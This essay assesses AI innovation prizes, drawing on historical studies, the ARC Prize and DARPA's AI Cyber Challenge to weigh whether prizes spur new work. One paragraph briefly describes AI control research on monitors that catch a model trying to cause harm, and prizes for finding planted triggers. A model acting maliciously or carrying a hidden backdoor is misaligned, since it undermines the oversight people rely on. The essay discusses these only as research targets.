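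Khan's *Prestige and Profit* (2017) examines several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts in London between 1750 and 1850, matched with patent records and biographies of the applicants. For a long time the Society refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. Those with commercially valuable ideas typically took out patents and ignored the prizes. Kudymowa and colleagues reply that inventors today can usually have both. Even so, the Society's experience gives a sponsor reason to expect little interest from companies whose best ideas are worth far more in the market than the prize.

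Supporters reasonably answer that prizes should be aimed at problems the market neglects and at people outside the large companies. Khan herself accepts that prizes may help where markets fail, as with medicines for tropical diseases. Some safety research faces a similar problem, because its benefits go largely to people who will never pay the company that does it. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to researchers outside the leading AI companies, for whom the cash would matter more.

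Money may also be less important than the comparison with Anthropic implies. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the farm-machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. They collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, then checked whether inventors took out more patents on the types of machine the Society had announced prizes for.

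From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. This made it less likely that the prizes simply went to types of machine that inventors were already improving quickly, which was the main difficulty in judging their effect. In those years each additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, while doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. The cash covered only about a third of the price of a single winning machine, but winners could advertise the Society's approval to buyers.

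The study by Brunt and colleagues is the best evidence that a modest prize can produce new inventions, but over the full century they found no reliable effect of either medals or money on the number of patents. They also could not rule out that inventors had delayed their work to fit the prize schedule. In 2011 they concluded that inventors switching from other subjects could not explain the increase in patents, but in the version published in 2012 they concluded that switching explained part of it.

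Prestige is not always enough to motivate competitors. In an experiment that Williams describes, more than 500 programmers worked for ten days on a problem from NASA. Groups offered $1,000 in cash performed nearly twice as well as groups that competed for a prize without cash. For an individual programmer, $1,000 may be worth some extra effort, which fits the argument for aiming prizes at people outside the large companies.

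Kudymowa and colleagues searched for studies that measured what prizes of this kind add to innovation, and found only the agricultural study convincing. They trusted the direction of its result but doubted that evidence from Victorian ploughs applied well to modern technology. They concluded, with medium confidence, that prizes can spur innovation, and advised funders to use them only in specific circumstances, such as when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. Starr cites the review as showing that little happens "that wouldn't have happened otherwise". This claim is stronger than the review's main finding, that good studies are mostly lacking.

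### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Delaney takes a middle position, arguing that prizes suit problems for which nobody can predict the winner and a solution is much easier to check than to find. By that test, the best candidates in AI safety are in computer hardware and security. One is a device that could be added to a data centre to stop its chips from training new AI models while still letting them run existing ones. Engineers could set cost and performance targets in advance and test whether a prototype met them.

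Delaney considers AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, moderately suited to prizes. Teams could compete to build a monitor from a weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions, with a minimum success rate and a maximum computing budget. Interpretability has some suitable problems, such as finding a planted trigger, but the field changes so fast that a prize for one approach could be out of date within a year. Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical specification for a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Delaney also considers AI policy research a poor subject for prizes.

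Even for suitable problems, Delaney would combine prizes with grants for people who can't pay for their own work, and with interim awards so that teams don't have to wait years for a single payment. The National Research Council gave the National Science Foundation similar advice in 2007. The Council proposed starting with a few prizes of $200,000 to $2 million, using interim awards for the hardest goals and sometimes running a grant competition alongside a prize. It thought the Foundation might need one to three years to plan prizes of $3 million to $30 million. It also warned Congress against setting the subjects and sizes of prizes in law.

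The AI Grand Challenges Act departs from much of that advice. Its deadline for the cancer competition leaves little time for planning. Its minimum prize would rule out a contest as small as the one for finding a planted trigger, and could prevent the Foundation from offering small interim awards under the new program.

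## Where the two sides disagree, and what AI competitions have shown

Supporters and critics of AI prizes disagree about whether a sponsor can make a goal measurable without defeating its purpose, whether a prize leads to work that would not otherwise have happened, and whether anyone uses the winning work afterwards. Four computing competitions held since 2006 provide evidence. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the closest test of the senators' idea, because DARPA applied the method of its vehicle races to AI.

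### Can a score capture the purpose?

The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE avoided having to choose a measure by letting each team set its own goal. XPRIZE announced the $5 million contest in 2016, with IBM as sponsor, and asked teams to show how people and AI could work together on a major social problem. Judges narrowed the field over several rounds and picked the winners in 2021. Zzapp Malaria, an Israeli company, won $3 million for software that helps health workers find and treat the standing water where mosquitoes breed. Aifred Health of Montreal won $1 million for a tool that helps doctors choose treatments for depression. Marinus Analytics of Pittsburgh won $500,000 for software that helps investigators find victims of human trafficking.

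All three winners were working on real problems, and Zzapp's software has guided mosquito control in São Tomé and Príncipe. But no common scale can rank a malaria program against a depression tool, so the result depended heavily on which work the judges thought mattered most. The contest also can't show how much AI improved, since no two teams attempted the same task. Marinus was supplying its software to police before the contest began.

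By contrast, the ARC Prize pays for a fixed test score. The AI researcher François Chollet designed its tests, called ARC-AGI, to measure how well a system learns something new rather than recalls what it has already seen. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing according to an unstated rule, then must apply the rule to a new grid. Entrants' programs run on hidden puzzles with limited computing power and no internet connection, which rules out the large commercial models. Entrants must publish their code to collect any money.

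This produced rapid, visible progress. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered and the best scored 24% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 contest offered $2 million across two tests. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the December 4 results, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won roughly $450,000, including an award for a paper.

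Commercial AI had reached that point earlier. When the third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize (2026) reported that at launch humans scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. Faisal reports that by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, but only with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

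The same dispute had come up twice before. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they can remember what they have done. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Both figures are accurate. The first compares models under equal conditions, and the second shows what a model can do with the tools its maker recommends. Before a contest starts, its sponsor has to decide which of these it is paying for.

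Astra can't win the contest, because it runs on OpenAI's servers and its code is secret. The best eligible entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score is therefore unclaimed and carries over to the next annual contest under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules. The organisers plan to release a fourth version, aimed at tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

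Critics can point out that each version of ARC-AGI stopped measuring what its designers cared about once machines passed it. One 2026 entry was a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Few people would call such a model generally intelligent, though its learning may be impressively efficient. Supporters can answer that each test was useful until machines passed it, and that the organisers then replaced it. The organisers also pay for papers, so judges can reward ideas that the score misses. They received 708 papers in 2026.

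The winning ARC code is free to use, and the contest's organisers credit it with spreading methods in which a program repeatedly improves its own answer (ARC Prize, 2025). On balance, the ARC Prize shows that a fixed score can drive research if the sponsor is prepared to replace the test every year or two. A private foundation can do that easily, but a federal agency that must consult the public and publish its success metrics in advance would find it harder, especially if the metric were written into law, as the AI Grand Challenges Act would do with its cancer goal.

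### Did the AI Cyber Challenge bring in new work?

DARPA wanted software that could find and repair security flaws without human help. Its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had used simplified programs on an artificial computer system. The new contest used real open-source software, the freely available code that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on. DARPA's partner in the contest was the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal agency modelled on DARPA.

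DARPA's *AIxCC* put the total prize money at $29.5 million, but most of it did not depend on the final. DARPA had first planned to support up to seven small firms through an ordinary federal research program. In December 2023 it replaced that plan with seven prizes of $1 million each (DARPA 2023). Judges awarded these the following March for written concepts, before the firms had entered a working system, so the prizes were effectively grants. Another $14 million went to the top seven teams in the semifinal. That left $8.5 million, or 29% of the total, for the top three in the final.

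In the August 2024 semifinal, nearly 40 systems searched altered versions of five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel. Together they found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15, according to DARPA (2024). The seven finalists then had a year to improve their systems and had to agree to release them as open-source software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $350,000 in credits for its models.

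*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organisers and members of several teams, gives the fullest account of the final. For about 143 hours in 2025, the seven systems worked on their own on code containing 63 planted flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. A system earned one or two points for an input that proved a flaw existed, for example by crashing the program, and three to six for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Correctly matching a repair to its flaw could earn up to seven more, while a wrong match lost points. The organisers based these values on how much of a programmer's time each result would save or waste.

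Systems earned fewer points if they answered slowly or submitted many wrong answers. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, had the second-highest score before the accuracy penalty but finished third, which cost it $1.5 million. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won $4 million with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, the New York security firm Trail of Bits.

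Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, on a different set of programs, they had found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

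To see how much of this was new, Zhang and colleagues tried existing tools on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 on its own. The teams' systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, mostly because language models could read the code and work out what input would trigger the fault. The researchers also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, the input that triggered each flaw, and it correctly repaired 33.

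They concluded that a system that simply applied such standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Reliability was the hard part, and two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one of the test programs, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space when prepared for testing. Like the desert race, the contest mainly rewarded teams that could make known methods work together for a long time without help.

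General-purpose AI then improved without any prize. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the Claude Code test in February 2026 with ten combinations of newer models and tools. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws. The task was easier than the contest's because the tools started with an input that triggered the flaw, while the finalists' systems had to find one. By May, companies were also using such models to find flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks told reporters that it had found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month (Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026)).

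The finalists' lead in repair quality was also short-lived. Of the general tools' repairs that passed every automatic test in 2025, experts judged 38% to 46% to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The share of wrong repairs was 16% and 21% for the two top-scoring teams in the final, and by February 2026 it was about 20% for the best general tools.

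The contest therefore probably brought automatic repair forward by months rather than years. That estimate could be too low if the AI companies learned from the contest they were helping to run, but nobody has measured whether they did. It could also be too high, because several finalists were established security research groups that might have built similar systems anyway.

### Does anyone use the winning work?

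The Netflix Prize is the best-known case of a sponsor not using the winning method. In 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting how customers would rate films. A team won in 2009 by blending a very large number of models. Netflix's engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy had not seemed worth the effort of building the full system into the service. By then customers were streaming films, and predicted ratings mattered less. The company did adopt two methods from a simpler entry that had won an interim prize in 2007.

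DARPA tried to avoid this outcome by requiring the finalists to release their code and adding $1.4 million for putting it to use. Each team could earn up to $200,000 for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Other people had much more trouble using the systems. In March 2026, *OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues, examined all seven and called them "largely unusable outside their original teams". An August version of the paper's summary applied that criticism only to "the majority" of them. The teams had built their systems for the contest's cloud computing service, which the organisers shut down after the final. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine a new program without that service.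 Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, adapted the winning system to run on ordinary computers and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

DARPA's rules gave teams generous budgets and did not score ease of installation, so the teams had little reason to build something a volunteer programmer could run on one machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a category with tight limits on computing.

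Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA particularly wanted to help, have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori turned its system into a commercial product but told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" such operators. Some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success in a project with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. It built an entirely new system for that project.

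The finalists say their tools remain worth using because they cost far less than general-purpose models. Trail of Bits' research director said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and learn little. The finalists have a stake in that comparison, and prices and models change quickly. Still, their systems have been used more in practice than the full winning entry in Netflix's contest, though mostly by the people who built them.

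### What would settle the dispute

Section 202 of the Senate text of the Future of AI Innovation Act would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study federal prizes. The study would examine, among other things, whether the technology would have appeared without the prize, whether the prize made it appear sooner, and whether a grant or contract would have produced something similar. Each of these questions needs a different comparison. A second study would examine the same questions for the AI competitions that the bill would create.

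To learn whether a prize produced something new, GAO would need similar problems for which nobody offered one. An agency could list 20 suitable problems, choose ten at random for prizes, and measure progress on all 20 with tests it had fixed beforehand. The effect of the prizes would be

(P₁ − P₀) − (N₁ − N₀),

where P is the average score on the problems with prizes, N is the average on those without, and 0 and 1 mark the start and the end. If scores rose from 30 to 60 with prizes and from 30 to 50 without, the prizes would account for ten of the 30 points. The agency would also have to check whether researchers had abandoned the other ten problems to chase the money. That would lower N₁ and make the prizes look better than they were, a difficulty that also arose in the study of Victorian farm machinery.

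To measure whether the prize brought the technology sooner, DARPA could have kept the final's 63 flaws secret and tested new general-purpose tools on the whole task every few months. If those tools had matched the winner after nine months, the prize would have produced a lead of about nine months. Team Atlanta's repair test comes close to this, but it left out the search for flaws. Future tests on the same flaws will be less reliable once the details are public, because AI companies may train their models on them. Tools that borrow from the finalists' published code would also make the lead look shorter than it was.

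A fair comparison of prizes and grants requires teams of similar ability working on the same problem. An agency could take 40 qualified teams, randomly assign half to compete for a prize, divide a sum equal to the prize among the others as grants, and give all the teams the same hidden test. It would have to count the cost of judging and report the losing teams' unpaid work separately, since the two sides disagree about whether that work is a saving or a waste.

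The AI Cyber Challenge provides only weak evidence about whether advance funding helps teams compete. Four of the seven small firms that received $1 million in advance reached the final, but so did three teams without that funding, including the winner. The judges had chosen the seven firms for their promising proposals, so the four finalists might have done as well without the money.

GAO could not run any of these experiments on contests that are already over. It could compare winners with teams that narrowly missed a prize, or check what entrants were working on before the announcement, but the results of either method would be open to dispute. To run the experiments in the new AI competitions, the agencies would have to choose the comparison problems and seal the tests before announcing the first prize, which Section 202 does not require.
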